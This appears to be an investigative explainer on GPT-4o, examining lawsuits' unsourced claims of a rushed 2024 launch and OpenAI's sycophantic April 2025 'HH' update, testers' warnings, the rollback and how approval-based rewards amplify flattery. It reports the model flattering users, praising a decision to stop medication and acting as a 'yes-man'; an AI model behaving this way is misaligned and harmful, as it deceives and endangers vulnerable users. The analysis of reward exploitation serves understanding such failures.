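Extra weeks of open-ended use might have been more productive than extra framework tests. OpenAI first noticed signs of attachment while people were simply using the model. If the launch version agreed with people too readily, those who talked to it for longer might have noticed that too. The benefit of more time is much clearer for persuasion, because OpenAI already had a test for it and, by Fortune's account, launched the model before the safety team had finished verifying the test results.

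## What do the lawsuits allege about the launch, and on what evidence?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Most of their case concerns how ChatGPT behaved towards him, but they also blame the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. They allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Florida's attorney general has since repeated this allegation almost word for word, but neither the Raines nor Florida has named a source for it. The Washington Post's account of the test week does not include it.

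The original suit claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family's October 2025 *First Amended Complaint* has seven paragraphs on the launch, under the heading "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam".

### The Raine family's version of the launch

The family alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May to come first. According to the family, the company then compressed months of safety evaluation into a week, Altman rejected the safety staff's demands for more time, and senior researchers resigned soon afterwards.

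The family's lawyers allege everything outside their clients' own experience "upon information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that plaintiffs believe a claim but have no first-hand knowledge of it. This is proper, since people who sue a company rarely have its internal records at the start, but the reliability of the launch claims depends on their sources.

| Allegation | Source the family gives | What independent reporting supports |
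|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May to beat Google | None | Unnamed sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI chose the date to get ahead of Google. This supports the motive, but not the original plan or Altman's role |
| OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week | "Reports", which the family does not identify | The Post's critics and the preparedness representative agreed on the week. Their accounts do not establish a plan for months of tests |
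| Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming | None | The Post did not report this. An unnamed source told Kahn and colleagues that Murati refused more time |
| OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe | An unnamed employee | The Post published the same remark from one unnamed critic |
| The preparedness team admitted that the testing was "squeezed" | The team, with no publication named | The Post quoted the team's representative, who also said that a week was enough |
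| The rushed launch set off an exodus of senior safety researchers | The dates of two resignations, and Leike's public criticism | The resignations did follow the launch, but Leike described a disagreement that was already long-standing |
| OpenAI had a pattern of rushed safety work | William Saunders | Saunders did describe one, but he had left about three months before the launch |

The one-week claim is the best supported, but the family overstates it, because the week covered only the final framework tests and not all the safety work. If OpenAI had planned months of further evaluation and then dropped it, a test schedule from early 2024 should show that, but nobody has published one.

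The evidence on the launch date is mixed. The preparedness team's representative told the Post that he realised in April that time would be tight. That would make sense if Altman had just brought the date forward, or if the date had stayed the same and the model was finished late.

The claim about Altman is the most serious of the seven and has the least evidence. In the closest published account, from Fortune, Murati refused the extra time. She may have been passing on Altman's decision, which would make the family right in substance, but no published evidence shows that she was.

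The family's choice of defendants suggests they don't know exactly who decided what. Besides Altman and three OpenAI companies, they are suing up to ten unnamed current or former employees for allegedly overriding recommendations to delay the launch, and up to ten unnamed investors for allegedly pressing OpenAI to release the model sooner. Their lawyers promise to add the names once they learn them. Murati is not a named defendant.

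It is also unclear which kind of testing staff wanted more time for. The family alleges it was red teaming, whereas the complaints in the Post were about the framework tests. Staff may have asked for more of both before 13 May, but the Post's article is not evidence that they did.

The family also alleges that the Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation by "post-PhD professionals" and outside auditors for high-risk systems. Even if it did, the allegation is weak because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium risk, and the rule would have applied only if that rating was wrong. The later doubts about the persuasion score could help the family here, but they do not mention those doubts in their account of the launch.

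### Why the family now alleges intent

In October 2025 the family changed its theory from recklessness to intentional misconduct. To show intent, the family has to prove something closer to a deliberate choice, not just that OpenAI took a serious risk without proper regard for the people it might hurt. The amended complaint accuses Altman of "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols" and OpenAI of purposely removing protections for users in crisis. It still alleges recklessness in places, including a reference to Altman's "reckless strategy" of rushing the release.

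How much OpenAI's knowledge matters depends on the claim:

- **Defective design** does not require knowledge. Under the California rules that the family cites, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. The Raines could win this claim even if nobody at OpenAI had ever raised a concern.
- **Failure to warn** covers dangers that the maker knew about or could have known about, given the science of the time.
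- **Negligence** depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care to prevent harm that it could foresee.
- **Punitive damages**, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, require more. California demands clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must generally have committed or approved the misconduct.

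The last rule probably explains why the claim about Altman is so valuable to the family. A warning that the chief executive received and dismissed could do far more to justify punitive damages than a tester's worry that never left the testing team.

Even then, the subject of the warning would matter. The known complaints from May 2024 were about the catastrophic-risk tests. An executive who knew those tests were hurried did not necessarily know the model might endanger a suicidal teenager. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg addressed a similar distinction in a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. According to the Daily Journal, he explained that failure to warn depends on the specific risks defendants knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

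The family tries to fill this gap with other evidence of what OpenAI knew. They allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after the launch. If such data exist, they could show that OpenAI kept offering a product it knew to be dangerous, but not what its leaders knew on 13 May. OpenAI's system card described signs of emotional attachment, which may be more useful to the family, but OpenAI did not date those observations.

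The family's best documents on intent concern the Model Spec, which OpenAI published on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines had instructed the model to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Model Spec instructed it to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources where appropriate, but not to "change or quit the conversation". The family argues that OpenAI dropped a firm refusal in order to keep people talking.

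Anyone can confirm that OpenAI changed the wording. The family's reading of the old rule is more debatable. They describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the definition they quote covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, which need not include a user's request for help. They offer no internal message showing that OpenAI changed the text to increase engagement, and no source for their claim that the hurried launch forced the company to write contradictory rules.

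The family also cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Adam Raine had died on 11 April, so the admission cannot describe the version he used or the one OpenAI launched in 2024. Earlier versions may have had the same fault to a lesser degree, but the family would have to prove that separately.

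### What discovery could add

A complaint lists accusations and is not evidence. Early in a case, a judge usually assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. So if a court lets the Raines' claims go forward, it will not have found that Altman overruled anyone.

The evidence comes mainly from discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. In a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers in the November 2025 cases predicted that discovery would involve "terabytes" of electronic data and depositions of numerous corporate and expert witnesses.

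A fairly small part of that material could settle most of the questions about the launch. Successive versions of the launch calendar would show whether and when OpenAI moved the date. A test plan from March or April 2024 would show how much evaluation the team had planned. Any written request for a delay, and the reply to it, would be the most important evidence. Altman and Murati could also testify about who made the decision, and members of the Safety Advisory Group could testify about whether they had wanted more time.

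Elon Musk's separate suit over OpenAI's turn towards profit has already made private company documents public. At the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read parts of his diary to the jury. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) draws on that diary, on a deposition by former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and on testimony by former board member Tasha McCauley. The passages it uses concern events up to the end of 2023, so they provide no evidence about the GPT-4o launch.

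State investigators can also demand documents. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT's users, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company promised to respond "constructively".

Even so, the public might never see the most useful documents. Companies often ask courts to keep internal records confidential, and a settlement can end a case before trial. Garcia v. Character Technologies, an earlier suit against a different chatbot company, settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

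### How later suits repeated the claim

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central claim, Fortune (2025) reported, was that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

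The Raines had alleged that staff wanted more time before the launch, while the new plaintiffs alleged that staff had already identified the flattery that later made GPT-4o notorious. The published reporting on May 2024 does not support the newer allegation. The critics in the Post's report expected the model to pass, and the later doubts that Kahn and colleagues described were about political persuasion. Someone at OpenAI may have warned about flattery before the launch, but the evidence would have to come from inside the company.

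The same lawyers wrote in their petition that the cases involve the same product "and even version". That is true only in the sense that the plaintiffs used a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model after launch, so what its staff knew about the launch version may not apply to the version a particular plaintiff used.

Private plaintiffs filed more cases in June 2026, including Carrier and Lines. In Carrier, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described it as one more in a series of cases alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or aided self-harm.

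Florida sued on 1 June 2026 under its consumer protection law, and its account of the launch closely follows the Raines'. Florida also alleges that the early date made "proper safety testing impossible", that OpenAI replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time. Its lawyers omitted the Raines' phrase "according to reports" and stated the one-week claim as fact. Elsewhere they cite the original Raine complaint.

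Florida's paragraph about the overruling has a footnote citing a Futurism article from 13 July 2024, the day after the Post's investigation appeared. The article supports the employee's remark about the party at the end of the paragraph, not the sentence about Altman, though a quick reader could miss this.

Florida's lawsuit includes material that the Raines lacked, most of it from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people. Altman reportedly told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. When board members asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of those features. In 2023 he reportedly said, citing legal advice, that another model did not need a safety review. OpenAI's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".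 Florida also quotes an email in which Jan Leike told the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission".

If these reports are accurate, they make it easier to believe that Altman would override a safety team. But the two incidents involving Altman happened before GPT-4o existed, and Leike's email is about the company's priorities in general. Florida has produced no new witness to the May 2024 decision and no internal document about it.

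Some of Florida's material weakens its own account. In another footnote, Florida blames the rushed review for the departures of Leike and Sutskever. But its complaint also describes memos from 2023 in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", so their conflict began well before the launch. Florida also dates the sycophancy "feature" to 2025 in one passage but lists sycophancy among GPT-4o's defaults in another. If the problem did begin in 2025, testing in May 2024 could not have found it.

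James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, made a stronger accusation at a news conference covered by Fortune (2026), where he said that OpenAI had "suppressed internal safety warnings". In the launch section of his complaint, he instead alleges that the chief executive refused requests for more time.

Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they filed separately but share the same lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that the company rushed successive releases with too little testing, although whistleblowers and other insiders had warned of the dangers.

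That charge covers a series of models, so the states do not need the story about Altman to prove it. They can compare OpenAI's public promises with its conduct over several years. Their cases also extend beyond GPT-4o to children's data and to AI agents that act against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman later in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* described the suit as a consumer protection case about a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

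The growing number of suits makes the claim about Altman look better established than it is. Lawyers routinely borrow from one another's complaints, so an unsourced claim can appear in several suits without any new evidence behind it.

### OpenAI's answer in court

In its response to the Raines on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company wrote that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors from years before he first used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported that the company also blamed his misuse of the product.

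OpenAI also relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them, according to *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Whether the law covers text generated by a company's own model is contested. If a court decided that it does, OpenAI could defeat many of the claims without any finding about the launch.

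The causation defence could have a similar effect, because a jury might accept that OpenAI rushed its tests but still decide that the rush did not cause this death. To prove causation, the Raines would need to show that a longer review would probably have found the relevant fault and led OpenAI to fix it. They use their figures on GPT-4o's weaker safety scores in long conversations to support the first point. Evidence about who refused a delay would not help prove either point.

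OpenAI's filing, like the family's complaint, is one side's account and should be read with caution. The company submitted the full chat transcripts under seal, Particle.news reported, so outsiders cannot check its description of them. OpenAI's clearest public reply about the launch itself is still its 2024 denial to reporters that it had cut corners.

### Where the California cases stand

The Raines' case is now part of a larger group. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits from several California counties as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431). Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and common legal questions for similar cases, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case.

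OpenAI and Altman supported the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the 12 cases, opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, the parties had to keep discussing unresolved discovery requests in good faith, but nobody could file a motion to force OpenAI to hand over documents, and OpenAI could not challenge the complaints.

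The group had grown to about two dozen suits by a hearing on 24 July 2026. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that it could soon reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. The Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, and its partners filed four more cases in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the group.

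Evidence could also emerge from the federal case before Seeborg. OpenAI asked him to pause it while the state cases went ahead, but he refused in April 2026. He doubted that the state proceedings would resolve the federal one, and he wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal court must wait.

The California cases were still active on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on the families' efforts in San Francisco. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the launch allegations are true, and there appears to be no public trial date. An undated Mondaq analysis noted that the court in the Raine case had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a legal duty, whether its product was defective, or whether it caused his death.

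## What did testers say about the April 2025 update?

The evidence of an internal warning is much firmer for the April 2025 update than for the 2024 launch. A week after the update's release, OpenAI disclosed that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off and that the company had released it anyway. The testers may have been more specific than this suggests, because employees later told the New York Times of a clearer warning.

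### How HH became the favourite

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the main source for what happened inside OpenAI before the release. The Times investigation, published in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation also revealed OpenAI's internal names for two versions of GPT-4o, GG for the one released in late March and HH for the April update.

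OpenAI's engineers had created many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They hoped to improve its science and coding skills and vaguer qualities such as intuition, and they were also working on its memory. The company picked the handful of versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

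HH also had to go through a vibe check by the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to a member of the team, they thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the vibe check after the A/B tests, but OpenAI's account of its usual process puts A/B tests last. The two may well have overlapped. The order matters because a warning after the A/B tests would have sounded to the people in charge like an objection to the version users had just picked, while an earlier one would have raised a doubt about one of several candidates.

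### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company did little else to announce it because it expected users to find the changes fairly subtle.

On the Friday, the day after the release began, a user on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also quotes him as conceding that GPT-4o "glazes too much", using internet slang for flattery. The word "lately" suggests that the user had noticed the problem before HH arrived.

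Over the weekend, users shared screenshots of the model's praise. One person on Reddit described telling ChatGPT that they had decided to stop taking medication. It replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey," according to Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Another user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". GPT-4o called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, praised the user's "incredible instinct" for making it just absurd enough to seem both risky and irresistible.

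Screenshots like these can't show how often the model behaved this way, since people share the worst replies and sometimes set out to provoke them. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, but it was monitoring use and feedback that weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should.

That Sunday, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although some parts were very good. He said some fixes would come that day and others during the week.

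OpenAI made its first fix late on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite these quickly, without retraining the model. Willison compared leaked copies from before and after the change and found that OpenAI had removed an instruction for GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI did not confirm which words had caused them.

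New instructions could have only a limited effect, because OpenAI had changed the model as well as its prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is embedded in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a prompt cannot simply switch it off. OpenAI used the new prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared to withdraw HH.

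OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. The ChatGPT teams met that day in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco offices to work out what had gone wrong. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version first, and paying users followed on Tuesday.

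OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did not mention the testers. It blamed the update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training and more control for users. Willison called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts in a longer post on 2 May, which Willison welcomed and compared to a good report on a service outage.

### Vague unease or a named fault?

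In the longer post, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

| | OpenAI's post of May 2025 | The Times investigation of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers noticed | A change in tone and style, and behaviour that "felt" slightly off | Over-the-top validation and too much eagerness to keep talking |
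| Whether anyone named sycophancy | Not explicitly during hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" | Yes, in the Slack channel |
| Who gave the information | The company | One team member for the verdict that HH felt off, and three employees for the channel |

OpenAI's statement, read narrowly, is compatible with what the employees said. The company denied only that testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy as part of the hands-on testing. In the same sentence, it acknowledged earlier discussions of the risk, which could have included the Slack channel. A tester might have written in the official feedback that the tone felt wrong, and used the word "sycophancy" only in the channel.

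Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say when the team created the channel, but they mention it between the vibe check and the decision to release, which implies that it existed before 25 April. They link it to HH, though staff had reasons to discuss flattery before that version existed. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* reported complaints that GPT-4o was relentlessly chipper and would not push back on users' worst ideas, and connected those complaints with the March update.

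OpenAI's leaders had seen another sign in March, when people emailed Altman and others to describe extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails had put this new behaviour "on our radar". The senders were mostly amazed rather than worried, and did not identify the problem themselves.

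The accounts' emphasis is harder to reconcile. A model that gives users exaggerated validation is sycophantic in the ordinary sense. If testers described HH that way before the release, OpenAI's "slightly off" was a serious understatement, and the testers' concern about "tone and style" may have been a milder version of the same complaint.

Both accounts have weaknesses. OpenAI wrote within days of the events and presumably had the testers' notes, but it had an interest in describing the warning as vague, because ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse. The employees spoke months later, when the fault was commonly called sycophancy, and people tend to remember their early doubts as clearer than they were. The Times interviewed more than 40 people for its investigation, but its account of the testers' warning relies on very few of them, and the article quotes no messages from the channel.

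Some members of the team were probably thinking about sycophancy before the release. There is much less evidence that anyone plainly told the decision-makers that HH was sycophantic and should not be released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not report who could read the channel or whether its members passed their concerns on.

A trade article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, gives a different explanation for why testers didn't flag sycophancy. It states that OpenAI had told them to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. This looks like a misreading, because OpenAI wrote that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, not that anyone had told them to be.

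Internal records could settle the matter. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed unanswered questions, including what OpenAI's messages and reports showed about sycophancy before 25 April and how the company responded. The Times answered some of these four months later. Joanne Jang, who headed the Model Behavior team, would be an obvious person to ask, but her public comment in the brief is about how OpenAI used feedback in training, not what her team reported.

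A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If the Slack channel still exists, its messages should show when the discussion began, who took part and what they said about HH.

### What a clearer warning would have changed

A manager can do little with a tester's report that a model feels off, because the manager can't look up a rule against it or measure it, and another tester may feel differently. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wrote that even the tester can find such an impression hard to trust, because odd models are common in AI development and testers can easily talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. Lambert estimated that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of other signals to check before a release. Most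 of them looked good for HH, and researchers who spend their careers improving scores are inclined to believe them.

If the testers had called the fault sycophancy, their warning would have been much harder to dismiss. OpenAI's Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", so they would have been reporting that HH broke a published rule, not just that they disliked its manner.

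They would also have given the company something to test. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law pointed to public sets of test questions. OpenAI was already working on its own evaluations but had not added them to its release process. Staff who suspected a specific problem could have put the same questions to HH and GG and compared the replies. Even a rough comparison would have given the testers a number to consider alongside the A/B results.

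How much blame OpenAI deserves depends partly on which warning it received. If the testers expressed only unease, the company gave too little weight to a signal it did not know how to interpret. If they named the specific problem and the people in charge heard them, the company skipped a fairly easy check and released a model that its own specialists suspected of having a known flaw.

The vagueness of the testers' feedback only partly excuses OpenAI. Vibe checks lose most of their benefit if a company disregards testers' impressions until somebody can define the problem. OpenAI could also have asked the testers what felt off and given them a few more days with the model. It has not disclosed whether anyone did.

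The testers' reaction may have been mild because they were probably comparing HH with GG, the version then in ChatGPT, which already flattered people. HH may have seemed only modestly more flattering. This is speculation, but it fits the word "slightly" and the concern about a change in tone.

### The choice as OpenAI described it

OpenAI described the decision as whether to hold back the update despite good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It launched the update because of the positive signals from users in the trial. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), an academic commentary, similarly interpreted OpenAI as attributing the error to giving its experts' results low priority.

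The wording of the question makes holding back the update sound rather unreasonable. "Only" and "subjective" diminish the testers' judgement, which is what OpenAI employed them for. The question also leaves out the options between launching and withholding. OpenAI could have postponed the release while the testers worked out what bothered them, run a longer trial, or looked again at the other finalists, since HH was one of a handful of versions that had scored well enough to reach the A/B tests.

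Waiting would have had fewer drawbacks than in May 2024. Users would still have had GG, which was already in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not planned a big announcement. Neither the company nor the Times mentioned a fixed deadline. The decision therefore seems to have depended more on which evidence OpenAI believed than on time pressure.

OpenAI admitted that releasing the update despite testers' concerns was "the wrong call". It wrote that the testers' assessments had been "hinting at something important" and had picked up on a blind spot in its other tests, and that it should have paid closer attention. There is little reason to doubt this admission, since it was against OpenAI's interest. It shows that testers expressed concern before the release and that OpenAI knew of the concern when it made the decision.

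OpenAI conceded that it had weighed the evidence badly, but not that it had knowingly released a sycophantic model, which is a narrower admission than some critics would like. It used "we" throughout when describing its decisions and named no one. It also described the assessments as hints, in keeping with its position that nobody had clearly identified the fault.

Lambert wrote in May 2025 that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the reaction. Lambert disagreed and called it a simple error of training and evaluation. People who trained model behaviour at several laboratories had given Lambert the impression that they were not thinking at all about keeping users hooked.

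The Times investigation later complicated this defence. By April 2025, whether users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and HH did well on it. The people training a model's behaviour may not care about return visits, but they do not necessarily choose which candidate to release. Still, wanting a model that brings people back is different from wanting to flatter them, and no published document shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted HH to be sycophantic. The speed of the rollback also suggests that the company had not expected the model to behave as it did.

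### Which version did users get back?

OpenAI told users that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", but did not say which version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was GG, the version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a model from November 2024.

OpenAI almost certainly went back to GG. In its release notes for 29 April, it wrote that it had reverted "the most recent update" to GPT-4o, and its longer post refers to "the previous GPT‑4o version". The general update before HH was the one of 27 March. Returning to the November model would also have undone that update and another from January, which does not match either description. According to the Times, OpenAI stopped at GG because it did not want to lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

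If the trade article is wrong, there is a plausible explanation. OpenAI offers developers some versions of its models under names that include a date. When it released GG, it offered them the model as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to add the improvements to a dated model in the following weeks. Someone looking through the dated names for the version before HH could easily have picked the November one. OpenAI's sparse labelling made this mistake easier to make, and Lambert complained at the time that HH had no official identifier.

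GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. On Sunday, the day before the rollback began, Altman publicly criticised "the last couple of" updates for flattery, which covered both HH and GG. OpenAI then began returning hundreds of millions of people to GG.

Restoring GG was a separate decision from the one that OpenAI called wrong. GG may well have been a large improvement on HH, and the company needed to act quickly. But it kept some of the flattery to keep the gains in ability, and in its post of 2 May it described GG as more balanced without mentioning that Altman had criticised that model too. Without a deployment test for sycophancy, OpenAI could not easily have measured how much of the problem remained. It is unknown whether the Model Behavior team had objected to GG before its release in March.

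Altman's remark could be more relevant to the Raine family's case than OpenAI's admission about HH, because it applies to a model that was in use before Adam Raine died. He died about two weeks after GG came out and two weeks before HH did, so GG was probably the version he used at the end of his life. However, the remark concerns an annoying personality, not advice about suicide, and Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March.

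GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental-health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine ended up in hospital. The two reporters described the chatbot as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some users throughout that spring and summer. They did not sort the cases by version, so the number involving GG is unknown, but HH was in general use for only a few days.

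## Why did user metrics favour a model that testers found off?

OpenAI trained HH partly to win users' approval, then judged it largely by how much users approved of it. The trial results showed that people liked the model's replies, but not whether they liked them because the answers were better or because they were more flattering.

### How a new reward tipped the balance

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including improvements in how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

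The most important change was probably the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to want it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery under control. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight the clicks received.

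In another invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a short story. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight and the main reward has the rest, the frank reply's total is 0.8 − 0.5*w* and the flattering reply's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is one third, and the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is larger.

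Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's preferences. Standard RLHF trains a model to earn more reward but penalises it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The ideal result multiplies each reply's starting probability by *e*^(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the reply's reward, and *β* is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting behaviour.

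When there are only two possible replies, training therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by *e* raised to the power (*β* × the difference in reward). The table shows the result for the short story, assuming a *β* of 10 and a model that flatters 20% of the time before training.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply's total | Flattering reply's total | Share of flattering replies after training |
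|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 7% |
| One third | 0.63 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 53% |

Raising the weight from 20% to 40% makes the training encourage flattery instead of suppressing it. If the training is five times as strong, the 31% rises to 83%.

Shapira and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common when it is over-represented among high-reward replies. The effect almost disappears if the model nearly always answered the same way before optimisation. Answers about well-known facts therefore probably change less than opinions about somebody's writing or marriage, where a model could plausibly answer in several ways. They studied agreement with users' false beliefs, which is narrower than flattery, but the same mathematics applies to any habit that a reward favours. In their computational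 experiments, rewards often differed in this way, and the differences shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and used its predictions as the reward. This would be unusual, because most reward models learn from pairs of replies and a click rates only one reply. Lambert suspected that the predictor was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise. Frequent praise earns a thumbs-up much more easily than better reasoning does. OpenAI has not confirmed this part of the explanation.

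There is less evidence about the other changes. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It did not explain how more recent data might have contributed. Memory is also hard to test. As Lambert pointed out, testers would have to invent many users with different histories, and they could never cover the full range of real ones.

### LUPO and the earlier warnings

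OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that described this training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies side by side and asked which was better. OpenAI turned those choices into a training signal. It called the method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization".

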